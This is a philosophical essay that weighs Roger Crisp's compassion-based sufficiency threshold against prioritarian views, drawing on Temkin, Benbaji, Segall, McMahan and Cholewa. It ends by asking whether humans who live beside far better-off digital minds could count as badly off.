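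### Bad luck, desert and envy

Temkin argues that fairness and compassion are separate concerns even when someone is badly off. In his example, John is equally miserable whether he deserved it because he ignored his own better judgement or was hit by a falling tree limb. Either way, Temkin feels compassion for him and would help if it cost little. But if the money would otherwise go to a worthy charity, he might help John only if John had been unlucky. He concludes that fairness gives a reason to help that compassion does not.

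Temkin expected Crisp to answer that undeserved misery warrants more compassion, and objected that this would bring fairness into the idea of compassion. Crisp replies that desert, not fairness, explains the difference. We can compare these explanations by removing Judy from the example and supposing that limbs have fallen on everybody else too. The unlucky John is no longer worse off than anyone, so he has no complaint of comparative fairness. He still seems to have a stronger claim to outside help than he would if he had knowingly caused his own misery, which desert can explain but comparative fairness can't.

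Crisp has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it relies on desert, and he thinks our intuitions about desert rest on insecure assumptions about free will. Without desert, the spectator would have no evident reason to treat the two Johns differently. Crisp leaves that possibility open, saying only that fairness isn't needed to explain why the cases differ, "if indeed" they do.

Desert also causes trouble for the welfarist restriction, the principle Crisp uses against levelling down, because the principle applies only to people who are *undeservedly* worse off. Temkin asks why desert should be the only exception. He thinks most people believe that an outcome is in one respect worse if vicious sinners fare better than saints than if both get what they deserve, even if the saints are equally well off either way. If desert can matter when it benefits nobody, perhaps fairness can as well.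 Crisp says he included the exception so that people who believe in desert could accept his argument, and suggests that they might later come to doubt desert too. But a firm believer in desert already thinks that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone, and so needs another reason to reject fairness.

Another of Crisp's reasons is his theory that the belief in fairness began as envy. He models it on John Stuart Mill's account of the sense of justice, which Mill traced to self-defence and sympathy. In Crisp's theory, envious people want others to lose what they have, and as cultures develop, envy felt on other people's behalf becomes a principle of fairness. He mentions that his two-year-old daughter and her friends had no moral notions he could discern but were "certainly envious".

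Temkin finds this very implausible. If you hate your neighbour for no good reason, Temkin says, his sympathy for you won't make him hate your neighbour too. He would share your grievance only if he thought it reasonable. He also doesn't think envy can explain why egalitarians feel guilty about their own good fortune, or why they condemn inequality between ancient clan leaders and followers who were all worse off than the egalitarians themselves. Crisp had allowed for such cases, because his claim was about where the principle came from, not what its supporters now feel.

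In his reply, Crisp speaks of resentment instead of envy. By sympathy he means a primitive "feeling along with" someone, which requires no judgement about whether their feelings are reasonable. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who finds no berries and is angry at a companion who has found plenty. The hunter-gatherer's anger would subside if the companion dropped the berries in a pond. Later he feels the same anger when another child finds more than his own child does, and then when one stranger does better than another.

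This deals with Temkin's point about reasonableness, but if a nonrational origin casts doubt on fairness, it should also cast doubt on the compassion that Crisp puts in its place. Crisp follows Mill in treating sympathy as something like an instinct, which other animals feel only for their offspring and humans can extend to all sentient beings. He could answer that resentment is suspect because another person's loss satisfies it, whereas compassion seeks someone's good. That repeats the levelling-down objection, and anyone who accepts that objection doesn't need the theory about envy. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, adds that envy has nothing to do with the priority view, which attaches no importance to differences between people as such. Even if Crisp's history were correct, it would not support a ceiling on priority.

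### Enough as the best possible life

Temkin leaves prioritarians to make their own case against the ceiling. He points out that they can't just say Becky comes first because she is worse off, since Crisp asks why being worse off should matter when both sisters are flourishing.

We can state the disagreement using a function *g*, where *g(w)* is the moral value of a life at welfare level *w*. Prioritarians rank outcomes by the sum of *g(w)* over everyone, and for them *g* always increases with welfare, but ever more slowly, so its graph keeps bending. If a sufficientarian gives no priority above the threshold and ranks outcomes there by total welfare, the graph bends below the threshold and is straight above it. (Crisp also gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, which a single curve of this kind can't represent.) The two sides could agree completely about bad lives and still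 disagree about whether the graph ever straightens.

Benbaji says that on the priority view, priority reaches zero only at "absolute perfection" or "bliss", where welfare can't increase any further. A prioritarian can therefore agree that people who have enough have no special claim, provided that "enough" means the best possible life. Crisp's own scale for weighted priority works this way, because it ends at 101, which he stipulates is the highest level anyone can reach. A prioritarian doesn't have to single out a lower level, so Arneson's complaint about arbitrary thresholds doesn't apply to the view.

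Prioritarians still need a reason to think the graph keeps bending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments, including one from Matthew Adler about people's claims. Each person has a claim to the outcome in which she would be better off, and its strength may depend on how much she would gain, how well off she already is, or both. Becky and Andrea would gain equally, but Becky is worse off, so her claim is stronger if starting levels count at all. But a sufficientarian can reply that starting levels count only below the threshold, and the argument doesn't show why that is wrong.

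Lara Buchak's argument, which the encyclopedia also describes, does apply at every level. She imagines a person who has an equal chance of being anyone in a population and who, to avoid risk, gives extra weight to the worse possibilities. In a population of one Rich and one Super-rich person, this person would prefer an even chance of 82 or 90 to an even chance of 80 or 92, although both average 86, and would choose the same way if every number were much higher. Buchak's method weights people by their rank, so it doesn't lead to Parfit's priority view, but it does imply that the worse off have priority no matter how good their lives are. The argument is weakest when the worst possible result is an excellent life, because Crisp could then question the extra caution.

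The encyclopedia uses a more direct counterexample from Nils Holtug to argue that compassion may never end. Half of a population lives for 100 years and the other half for 300. Everyone is equally well off at each moment, and welfare is proportional to the length of life. Suppose that 100 years is exactly enough, and that a life-prolonging drug could be distributed so that everyone lived for 200 years instead. Most people would probably think this better. A sufficientarian who cares only about total welfare above the threshold must be indifferent between the two outcomes, and would prefer the unequal one if the longer lives lasted 301 years. A prioritarian who thinks a unit of welfare matters half as much when it goes to someone with twice the welfare would accept as little as about 173 years each to avoid the inequality.

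The case is awkward for Crisp because he thinks about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. But our intuitions about it may be unreliable for the same reason Temkin gave for distrusting the Beverly Hills case. An extra century probably seems more valuable to someone who would otherwise die at 100 than to someone who has already lived for 200 years, and it is hard to keep in mind that both would gain equally. Crisp could also raise the threshold to 300 years, but Benbaji warns that people just below it, whose lives were already very good, would then have absolute priority over people just above it.

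Prioritarians could also adopt a threshold and still give priority to the worse off above it. In *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, Brown (2005) accepts Crisp's objections to the particular prioritarian views Crisp considers, but proposes another version meant to escape them. The view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Brown gives absolute priority to people below a threshold and weighted priority to the worse off on either side of it. With a threshold of 60 and Crisp's weights, the ten people in pain come before the 15,000 who would get chocolates, because only the ten are below the threshold. The 10,000 Super-rich get the wine ahead of ten Rich, because weighted priority allows numbers to count. This view therefore matches Crisp's judgments in both the case that caused trouble for weighted priority and the case that caused trouble for discounting numbers.

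This combination keeps Casal's positive thesis and drops the negative one. In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) attributes a similar conclusion to her, that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. Farrelly agrees that the negative thesis is wrong, but his main worry is about people below the threshold. A principle that counts how many people fall short gives little help when disadvantaged people compete for health care, and he thinks sufficientarians would have to adopt some form of priority in such cases. Crisp already gives weighted priority below the threshold. Brown's view continues it above the threshold, so the two disagree when there are ten people in each group and everyone would gain equally from the wine. On Crisp's weights, wine for the Rich is worth 410 and wine for the Super-rich 210, so Brown's view favours the Rich, while Crisp's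 favours neither group.

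## Whether compassion finds the threshold or assumes it

Crisp and Brown disagree about what happens above the threshold, but both need one. Richard Arneson doubts that anyone can find it, because he sees a "smooth continuum of possible levels of overall capability for flourishing". He was writing about Martha Nussbaum's view, which concerns what people are able to do and be, but the challenge applies equally to welfare. If lives can be slightly better or worse all the way from misery to bliss, why should a welfare level of 60 be enough and 59 not?

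Crisp doesn't have to name an exact number. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, separates the level of a threshold from what makes it valuable to reach, and points out that people can agree some lives are plainly deprived without agreeing on a poverty line. But Arneson says he can't make out even "a broad thick line". Even if the threshold is vague, Crisp has to explain what changes there.

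Crisp also has to explain why a small gain that crosses the threshold should matter so much. Suppose the threshold is 60, X is at 59 and Y is at 90. X has priority over Y. If X rises to 61, the gap between them shrinks only from 31 to 29, yet X's priority disappears. Benbaji notes that a sufficientarian can avoid this jump by letting priority fade gradually to nothing as people approach the threshold. Crisp can't do this because he gives absolute priority to everyone below it.

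In a footnote, Crisp says that compassion answers Arneson, because we can ask where the spectator's compassion stops instead of choosing a level ourselves. Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, is sceptical, arguing that an impartial observer should have reasons for her emotions. Arneson can still ask why her compassion stops there and not higher or lower.

### Benbaji's circularity objection

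In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, published a year later, Benbaji developed this doubt into an argument that Crisp's reasoning is circular. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Crisp wants to show that people above a certain level have no special claim to help, and his evidence is that the spectator would feel no compassion for them.
2. Ordinary compassion doesn't support this, because we can feel it for anyone in pain, however good that person's life is.
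3. Crisp therefore relies on theorised compassion, which excludes feelings that don't correspond to just claims.
4. To know whether a feeling counts as theorised compassion, we must already know whether the person has a just claim.
5. Prioritarians think people have such claims at every level short of the best possible life, so they will expect the spectator's compassion to continue all the way up.
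6. If Crisp replies that compassion for the well off doesn't track justice, he is only repeating that the well off have no special claim. The absence of theorised compassion above some level therefore can't show that nobody above it has one.

Benbaji illustrates the objection with two intuitions: that it doesn't matter whether fine wine goes to the Rich or the Super-rich, and that sparing a super-rich person pain is more important than giving good chocolate to people who are badly off. Crisp accepts the first because we feel no compassion for the Rich. We do feel compassion for the super-rich person in pain, but he says this compassion doesn't track justice. Benbaji thinks Crisp needs an independent account of justice to explain why he trusts our compassion in the first case but not the second.

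Crisp can partly answer this, since he allows present welfare to count as well as lifetime welfare. If the super-rich person's pain is severe enough, she is badly off for now, and theorised compassion is appropriate. This answer covers agony but not the headache that Crisp treats as a matter for mere benevolence. Somewhere between the two, a person's present condition becomes bad enough to give her a claim, and Arneson can ask why the threshold falls there.

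Some of Crisp's adjustments to ordinary compassion, such as removing partiality, are not circular, because we don't need to know what justice requires to see that a spectator who favours her own friends is partial. But he reclassifies concern for the headache sufferer because she is well off, and whether well-off people can have special claims is the question in dispute. If "compassion" means giving special weight to the badly off, the spectator feels none for the well off by definition. A prioritarian can then deny that priority depends on compassion in that sense. Crisp thought a just spectator would not help us find out what justice requires, and a spectator whose compassion tracks just claims seems no more helpful.

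### Segall and the vein of gold

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks what value could make it better for people to have enough. He considers the virtue of compassion, but objects that it belongs to whoever gives the help, so it can't explain why an outcome is better when nobody helps. Suppose Smith is below the threshold until he strikes a vein of gold, which lifts him over it. Nobody has acted more virtuously than before, yet every sufficientarian thinks the outcome is better.

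As it stands, the example proves little, because Smith has gained welfare and almost everyone thinks that is good. It works better if we compare Smith's luck with an equal gain for Jones, who is already above the threshold. A sufficientarian of Crisp's kind must say that the outcome is better if Smith finds the gold than if Jones does, and compassion can't explain why if it is only a virtue of givers.

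Segall objects only to claims about how good outcomes are. He explicitly does not challenge the view that we have stronger duties to people who don't have enough. Someone who holds that view can say compassion explains why we should help Smith, without saying anything about gold that nobody gave him. But Crisp uses the spectator to rank outcomes, so he can't answer Segall by talking only about duties.

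Crisp can answer that his spectator is an imagined onlooker, not the person giving the help, and that she would prefer Smith to find the gold whether or not anyone could have arranged it. Her compassion is a response to Smith's condition, so she can rank outcomes produced by luck as easily as those produced by charity. Segall allows, in a note, that Crisp may use compassion only to locate the threshold, not to explain why it matters. But he says something else must then explain why it matters, and if that is justice, we should rely on justice directly. This is close to Benbaji's objection.

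Segall then looks for another value that could explain why helping the badly off matters more. The size of the benefit can't explain it, since a spoonful of caviar might give a hungry homeless person and a wealthy enthusiast the same satisfaction. Total welfare can't explain it either. If the threshold is 20, sufficientarians prefer two people at 21 and 22 to two people at 19 and 25, although the second pair has one more unit of welfare in total.

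A threshold can even conflict with a single person's prospects. Suppose Bob is equally likely to be at 19 or at 21, and someone must choose his treatment before finding out which. The first treatment would put him at 21 either way. The second would leave him at 19 if he is there, but raise him from 21 to 30 otherwise. Crisp's principle favours the first, although the second gives Bob a higher average, 24.5 against 21. Segall concludes that the value of sufficiency can't consist in being better for anyone. This doesn't contradict Crisp's welfarist restriction, which applies to outcomes rather than gambles, because the first treatment is better for Bob if he is in fact at 19.

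Prioritarians can say that a unit of welfare has more value when it goes to someone worse off. Segall finds no comparable value that sufficientarians could appeal to. He considers autonomy, but doubts that it has value apart from the welfare of the people who have it. *Sufficiency Grounded as Sufficiently Free*, a reply to Segall, argues that autonomy is a promising basis for sufficiency. A threshold based on autonomy would not need a compassionate spectator, though Arneson could still ask how much autonomy is enough.

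Segall may be asking more of sufficientarians than of their rivals. If prioritarians can take it as basic that a unit of welfare matters less and less as a life improves, perhaps sufficientarians can take it as basic that this decline stops at some level. Segall would reply that sufficientarians have to explain why it stops at that level. This is a reasonable demand, but Arneson makes it too, and Segall presents his own argument as independent of the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary.

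### Detecting claims or creating them

The spectator's compassion might detect claims that people already have, or it might create them. Crisp seems to have detection in mind, since he calls the spectator a heuristic, a device for working out what justice requires.

A heuristic doesn't have to prove anything by itself. We could start from cases on which most people agree, such as relieving ten people's pain before giving chocolates to thousands, and work out what sort of spectator would give those answers. We could then ask what she would say about harder cases, much as we check a thermometer at known temperatures before relying on it at others. This suits Crisp's modest aim, stated in a footnote, of suggesting that compassion might help us to construct a plausible principle without recommending any particular conception of it.

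Agreement about pain and chocolates doesn't establish an upper limit to priority, since Brown's view gives the same answer without one. To establish the limit, Crisp needs his verdict on the Beverly Hills case, which some people reject. In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa (2024) considers the version Crisp intended, in which the Rich and the Super-rich are the only people in their world, and sees a strong moral reason to give the wine to the Rich, though the larger number of Super-rich might outweigh it. Anyone who starts from that judgement will imagine a spectator whose special concern extends above 80. The heuristic can help Crisp organise his own intuitions, but it gives people who don't share them no new reason to accept a limit.

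If the spectator's compassion creates claims, the circularity disappears. Similarly, a candidate wins an election because people vote for her, and there is no fact about who won before they vote. On this reading, the Rich would have no special claim because an impartial and compassionate spectator would give them no special concern. This can also account for the vein of gold, because claims depend on what an imagined spectator would feel, not on whether anyone actually shows compassion.

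But Crisp would then have to describe the spectator's feelings without mentioning just claims. He could no longer dismiss her compassion for the headache sufferer, or for Temkin's John when John has caused his own misery, on the ground that it doesn't correspond to a just claim. If she had ordinary compassion, corrected only for partiality, she might well feel special concern for both. If she did, her compassion would not stop at any particular level of welfare. The choice of virtue would also matter more, because her character would determine what is just.

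Benbaji also holds that the spectator's emotions should have reasons. If her compassion stops at 60 because someone at 60 lacks nothing important, that seems enough to explain why claims end there, whatever she feels. If it stops at 60 for no reason, the threshold is arbitrary. A defender of the second reading can resist this choice by comparing compassion with amusement. A joke has features that make people laugh, but perhaps it is funny only because people are disposed to laugh at such things. Likewise, lacking something important could matter only because a compassionate spectator would respond to it. The comparison is reasonable, but amusement usually fades gradually as jokes get worse. If compassion fades in the same way as lives get better, it supports priority that tapers off, not absolute priority that ends suddenly.

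Crisp ties compassion to a lack, so he has to say what a person below the threshold lacks. It can't be just anything that would improve a life, or everyone whose life could be better would lack something.

### Personhood, pain and luxury

Benbaji defends thresholds without appealing to compassion. He compares being badly off with being tall. A tall person is someone whose height exceeds the average by some stipulated amount, and once we know everyone's height, calling someone tall adds no information. If "badly off" is like that, Arneson is right that the threshold is arbitrary. Benbaji thinks it is more like "in pain" or "a person", which mark differences of kind. He proposes at least three thresholds.

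The lowest threshold is personhood. The mental capacities that make someone a person come in degrees, but Benbaji holds that a being either is a person or is not. Losing some of these capacities usually lowers a person's welfare, so he thinks there is a level of welfare below which someone ceases to be a person. He puts it at −30. In his example, X will fall from just above that level to −31 without help, but the same resources could instead raise Y from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks helping X is urgent even though Y would benefit more, and that this priority would disappear if X were slightly better off and in no danger of losing his personhood.

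The pain threshold applies to moments rather than to whole lives. Suppose X is about to have a painful experience that would put his welfare at −1 while it lasted. A pill would keep him at 0, but it could instead give Y a pleasure that puts her at 10. Benbaji would give X the pill. If the pill would raise a third person, Z, from 0 to 1, Z would have no priority over Y, because Z is not in pain. Benbaji extends this threshold to poverty, which can fill a life with pain and frustration.

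The highest threshold is luxury. People above it are so well off at the time that any small benefit would be a luxury, such as another holiday or a better wine. Benbaji thinks benefits to people who are doing moderately well take priority over benefits to people above this threshold.

On this view, the worse off have priority only when a threshold separates them from the better off. Benbaji therefore rejects the weighted priority that Crisp gives to the worse off below his single threshold. He imagines that Alice has five years to live and Bob has three. Both will be in severe pain, but their lives will still be worth living. A scarce medicine could give one of them a happy year without pain. Benbaji sees no reason to prefer Bob, although Bob is worse off. He admits that many people would disagree if the two were the same age and their lives had gone equally well so far.

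Benbaji is right that two lives can be close on a scale and still differ in an important way. A fall of one degree can turn water into ice, but we can tell water from ice without a thermometer. A threshold of welfare likewise needs a change we can recognise without first deciding that a certain number is enough.

Personhood seems to provide a threshold, but it is doubtful that X loses only about one unit of welfare. Benbaji assumes that someone who ceases to be a person no longer has a life worth living, and he thinks that someone with a painful disease could rationally prefer her condition to that of a contented infant. If he is right, ceasing to be a person is a great loss of welfare, and the size of the loss can explain why helping X is urgent. Benbaji admits in a note that the change might be relatively big, because the boundary of personhood may have a wide borderline region. If we insist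 that X loses only one unit, the urgency must come from his loss of moral status, which is how Benbaji explains it. But then the threshold isn't one of welfare, because a person in agony could have lower welfare than a contented animal that is not a person.

Pain is easier to recognise, but assigning numbers to it raises a similar problem. If sparing X a pain of −1 matters more than giving Y a pleasure of 10, perhaps the pain is worse than −1. Benbaji replies that we could redescribe the case this way, but that it is more natural to say a unit of pain matters more than a unit of pleasure.

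He also considers whether Y could compensate X for enduring the pain. Suppose Y would be at 0 without the pill, but could take it and then give X something worth three units to each of them. X would then be at 2 and Y at 7, whereas giving X the pill would leave both at 0. A rule that always put preventing pain first would still give X the pill, leaving both worse off than the trade would. Benbaji concedes that this would be counterintuitive, and his point about units does not solve the problem.

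The luxury threshold is the hardest to defend. We can recognise pain without knowing how good someone's life is. But Benbaji identifies luxuries as small benefits to people who are already very well off, so we would have to know who is that well off before we could say what is a luxury for them.

His earlier argument from needs has the same difficulty. Many people think that meeting one person's need should come before satisfying another's mere desire. But if Bill Gates wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice, he needs a private jet, and few people would think this need urgent. Benbaji concludes that a need matters morally only if the person would be badly off without what he needs, and infers that people who take needs seriously must already believe in a line between being badly off and not. They may well believe in one, but they can't use needs to find that line if they must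 first know who would be badly off.

The luxury threshold is also the one most likely to matter for humans who lived beside successors, if those humans were free of pain and their personhood was secure. If they were below the threshold and the successors above it, Benbaji's view would give the humans some priority, even if their lives were good enough to end the special claim that Crisp recognises.

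## Whether the threshold is the same for every being and every world

Humans living beside successors might have enough by present standards but not by a standard the successors had raised. Crisp asks whether trillions of far better-off beings elsewhere would raise the spectator's threshold. He is wondering whether his judgment that the Rich, at 80, have enough relied on too narrow an idea of how good a life can be. He finds this hard to answer, and his estimate that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough, is only an intuition.

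Crisp gives no argument for this, and it isn't clear why the trillions should matter to the spectator. They might be evidence that welfare goes much higher than she had thought. But a well-informed spectator would only need to know that such lives were possible. If that knowledge raised her threshold, humans would be below it already, and the arrival of successors would change nothing. Alternatively, the trillions might matter because they exist, so that a good human life stops being good enough once others have much better ones. The threshold would then depend on a comparison, although Crisp denies that it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others. His remark about a narrow idea of welfare fits the first interpretation better. Cholewa calls the passage very ambiguous and thinks Crisp probably means one static threshold for every comparison, even between possible worlds.

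The figure of eighty years is open to doubt partly because it is close to what a fortunate person can now expect. McMahan points out in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that we want to say almost everyone was unfortunate in periods when human life was generally short and brutal, even though their lives were normal for the time. Long-lived successors might think the same about us. Crisp could answer that we know what those earlier lives lacked, such as safety and health, whereas the successors would only have more of what a good human life already contains. That claim about the successors may be false if they had goods that no human can experience.

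### A contented dog

Crisp's claim about "any being" also applies to animals. He imagines 1,000 humans in considerable pain, at level 6, and a contented dog at level 3. We can either relieve the humans' pain, raising each of them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits for life, raising it to 4. If the threshold is 5, only the dog is below it, so the Compassion Principle gives the dog's gain of one unit absolute priority over the humans' total gain of 14,000.

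Crisp goes through the main theories of welfare and finds that most humans do better than most animals on all of them, so it doesn't help to say that the dog must be better off than the numbers indicate. Human lives contain more enjoyment, partly because they are longer, and humans have more numerous and complex desires and more of the goods on an objective list. The spectator also can't favour humans for being human. Most people care more about human slavery than about factory farming, but an impartial spectator would count equal benefits equally, whatever the species.

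A threshold of 5 makes the problem look worse than it is, since people in considerable pain at level 6 are far short of eighty years of high-quality life. If the threshold is above 20, the humans and the dog are all below it, and the size and number of benefits count. On the weights Crisp used against the priority view, raising one human from 6 to 20 is worth 95 + 94 + … + 82 = 1,239, so relieving all 1,000 scores 1,239,000. One dog's biscuits score 98, so it would take 12,643 dogs to outweigh the humans. But the same difficulty arises above a higher threshold. If the threshold is 60 and a thousand people could rise from 61 to 90, one dog's biscuits still come first, provided they are more than a trivial benefit.

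Crisp is willing to accept this kind of result. If the spectator's compassion depends only on how much welfare a being has, she feels more for the dog than for the humans. Crisp can bring himself to feel something similar for contented animals, though he thinks "pity" might be a better word. He mentions the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who is said to have pitied his cat for being a cat. In McMahan's version, when McTaggart found the cat asleep in his favourite armchair, he would leave it there out of pity for its misfortune in not being a person.

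This makes the eighty-years answer harder to defend. If a contented dog is an object of compassion because its capacities are so limited, successors could say the same about a contented human. Crisp can consistently reply that a good human life is above the line and a good dog's life is below it, but he has to explain why the line falls there and not between humans and successors. Humans may have no idea what they are missing, but a spectator who takes up the position of everyone affected would know, much as McTaggart had some idea of what his cat was missing.

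### Measuring a life against what it could have been

Crisp's alternative is to let compassion depend on what McMahan calls *fortune*, which is how well a life is going relative to some appropriate standard. A dog with little welfare may still be flourishing, while a human adult with the same amount would be very badly off. McMahan thinks claims of justice depend on fortune, not on the level of welfare, which would explain why hardly anyone believes we owe animals compensation for being born animals.

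McMahan rejects the obvious standard for misfortune, which is what is normal for the being's species. He imagines that scientists give a chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child, and that brain damage later returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It is then doing as well as others of its species, yet it seems to have suffered a misfortune like the one a child would suffer from the same damage. McMahan also finds it absurd that, if enhanced chimpanzees bred until they outnumbered ordinary ones, the species standard would make the ordinary ones unfortunate although nothing in their lives had changed.

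McMahan prefers to compare individuals with themselves. His standard is the welfare made possible by the highest mental capacities that an individual has had, or had the native potential to develop. If a stroke had left the philosopher Bertrand Russell as contented as a dog, he would have been terribly unfortunate because he had been capable of so much more, whereas a normal dog in the same state isn't unfortunate at all. McMahan remarks that we don't regard ourselves as unfortunate for not being gods. By the same reasoning, humans would not be unfortunate merely for not being successors.

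McMahan accepts that, by this standard, people born with severe cognitive disabilities need not count as badly off in the sense that matters to justice, since they may never have had the potential for a higher level of welfare. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, objects that this revises ordinary moral thought far more than McMahan's arguments require. Anyone able to design minds could also abuse the standard, since a being created with very little potential would have no grounds for complaint as long as it fulfilled that potential.

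McMahan also admits that he can't say where native potential ends. If a technology could enlarge a dog's brain, we might say that dogs have the potential for higher capacities, and then every contented dog would be unfortunate. He wants to exclude changes that come from outside, but when a drug supplies a chemical that someone's brain lacks, we think it awakens a potential that was there all along, and he isn't sure that grafting brain tissue would be very different. Successors might be able to offer humans such changes. Whether a contented, unenhanced human was fortunate would then depend on whether those changes counted as part of human potential.

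### Three standards applied to humans and successors

The table uses invented figures. The best possible life has a level of 100 for a human and 1,200 for a successor. The fixed line is 60, the rising line is half the level of a typical successor, and the fortune line is half the level the individual could have reached.

| Standard | Where the line falls | Contented human, 55 | Flourishing human, 80 | Deprived successor, 550 | Typical successor, 1,000 |
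|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 60 for everyone | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| Level that rises with the successors | 500 for everyone | Below | Below | Above | Above |
| Fortune | 50 for humans, 600 for successors | Above | Above | Below | Above |

The line is fixed if compassion depends only on how much welfare a being has and "enough" means the same for every being. Flourishing humans then have no priority, however much better off the successors are. If only total welfare matters above the line, which Crisp allows is possible, we should take 20 units from a flourishing human whenever a successor would gain 21.

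The line rises only if we also assume that what a person lacks depends on how well others live. Since no human can get past 100, humans would then remain below the line however much their lives improved. Crisp has a good reason to reject this standard. If a typical successor's life fell from 1,000 to 150, the line would drop to 75 and flourishing humans would be above it. They would no longer count as badly off, though none of them had gained anything. Anyone who thinks it is good in itself for people to be above the line would have to see this as an improvement in one respect, and so would face a version of the levelling-down objection.

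The rising line also has no natural stopping point. If beings at 10,000 appeared and the line rose to half their level, the successors would be below it too. Crisp applies weighted priority below the line, so once the line was above almost everyone, his view would differ little in practice from the priority view he wanted to replace.

The fortune standard requires a different premise, that a person lacks only what that same individual could have had. It counts the contented human as well off at 55, though below the fixed line. It also gives the deprived successor priority over the contented human, although the successor's life is ten times as good. McMahan's treatment of Russell points toward that priority, but many people who agree with him about Russell would probably hesitate to accept it. Russell after his stroke is no better off than the dog, whereas the successor has far more than the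 human and lacks only what it might have had.

### Whether humans and successors share a world

The rising line treats the trillions in distant galaxies the same as successors nearby. Cholewa thinks the distinction matters, and tests it with three versions of the Beverly Hills case, in which wine can go to ten Rich people or to 10,000 Super-rich. In the first, both groups live in our world alongside billions of people who are worse off, and we may also give the wine to nobody. He leaves this version unsettled. In the second, which is the closed world Crisp intended, he gives the Rich some priority because they are undeservedly worse off than the rest of their society. In the third, each group has its own world, with no connection in space or time, and he finds it natural to give the wine to the Super-rich.

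The last version is hard to interpret because there are a thousand times as many Super-rich as Rich, so someone who thought the Rich had a somewhat stronger claim could still favour the Super-rich in every version. A fairer test would put ten people in each group. Cholewa's view would then imply that the Rich come first if the groups share a society and that neither comes first if they don't. Sharing a society would make no difference on a prioritarian view or on Crisp's. Separating the worlds probably weakens the feeling that the Rich have been treated unfairly, but it is less clear that it removes every reason to prefer them.

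To accommodate both of his judgements, Cholewa proposes two thresholds. The static one, which is 25 in his example, works like Crisp's and carries absolute priority. The moving one depends on the society and carries only some priority. If the worst-off group is at 30 and the best-off group is at 50, the moving threshold might be 40, so the people at 30 have enough by the static threshold but not by the moving one. Once everyone has passed 40, the moving threshold rises to 45. Cholewa doesn't give a formula, but his figures fit a threshold halfway between the worst off and the best off. With flourishing humans at 80 and successors at 1,000, that threshold would be 540, which no human could reach.

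Because the moving threshold rests on comparative fairness, Cholewa applies it only to groups we can "reasonably" compare. His clearest example of groups we can't compare is two populations in unconnected worlds that don't know about each other. He leaves the exact limits to further research, though he suggests the relevant group in politics might be a nation or a body such as the European Union.

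If successors controlled the human economy, humans would almost certainly share a world with them in this sense, because each would know about the other and both would depend on the same resources. Crisp's trillions are a harder case, since they are in our universe but have no dealings with us. Successors who leave for distant stars are a harder case too. If their departure ended the comparison, humans would lose their claim under the moving threshold while remaining just as far behind. That would be strange if the successors had taken most of the resources with them.

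McMahan reaches a similar distinction in a different way. He imagines someone who wakes up to find that everyone else's mental capacities have greatly increased. He would be unfortunate, partly because he might be lonely and the others might outcompete him, and partly because he compares himself with them. But suppose he belonged to a small colony on a distant planet that had hardly any contact with Earth, and learned that everyone on Earth had been enhanced. He probably wouldn't think he had become unfortunate, since he would compare himself with the other colonists.

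Humans living beside successors would resemble both of these people. They would face powerful competitors nearby, but they would still have one another for company and comparison. If competition made their lives worse, that loss would count even under a fixed threshold. But McMahan thinks the comparison itself gives nobody a claim of justice, because it depends on which group people happen to identify with. Cholewa, by contrast, thinks people in the same society have a claim because others are doing better.

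Grau gives comparisons a larger role than McMahan does. He thinks that if most humans became far more intelligent, someone born with what is now normal intelligence would suffer a tragic deprivation, unless we came to see the enhanced humans as a different kind of being. We could easily see AI successors as a different kind, so this exception could apply to them. But Grau reports that McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, also allows comparisons with all other persons. If successors are persons, that comparison would make even a flourishing human look deprived.

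### How much better off digital minds could be

A successor at 1,000 is only an assumption so far. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons to think that machine minds with conscious experiences and desires could have much better lives than humans. If welfare is pleasure, human biology produces it poorly, because boredom and tolerance limit most of our enjoyments. Pain may also be more intense than pleasure, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, while no single meal does nearly as much good. Engineers could leave out these limits and perhaps design pleasures as intense as the worst torture. If welfare is getting what one wants, they could create minds whose only desire is easily satisfied, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist, though some desire theorists would not count such a desire.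 Machine minds could also far exceed humans in many of the goods on objective lists, including knowledge and achievement.

Some of these possibilities are doubtful. Shulman and Bostrom question the idea that a pleasure that completely absorbs a mind is already as intense as pleasure can be, because a larger mind could plausibly contain more of it. Comparing the strength of desires is harder, because multiplying the strength of all an individual's preferences by a thousand wouldn't change its choices. On a pure desire theory, then, the figures 80 and 1,000 mean nothing without a common scale. We need such a scale to tell who is badly off by a fixed or rising line, though not by the fortune standard, which compares each individual with itself. Even with the fortune standard, we would still need a common scale to compare the benefits we could give to different beings.

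Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. Such a being need not be well off, since a mind could need very few resources to benefit and still have a miserable life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related objection, that their paper conflates what one digital mind could outweigh with what a great many could. Shulman and Bostrom expect super-beneficiaries partly because people could copy digital minds quickly. But a billion minds at 80 are no better off individually than one human at 80, so their number doesn't affect which of them are above the threshold. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin discuss both a population explosion through copying and individual minds with a wider range of welfare than humans have.

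Experts seem to expect vast numbers of digital minds before they expect many individual minds with far more capacity for welfare than a human. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, asking them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that individual minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. The forecasts are speculative, and the sample probably overrepresented people who think digital minds are likely or important. Still, they suggest that humans might live for some time among vast numbers of digital minds whose individual lives were not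 vastly better than human lives.

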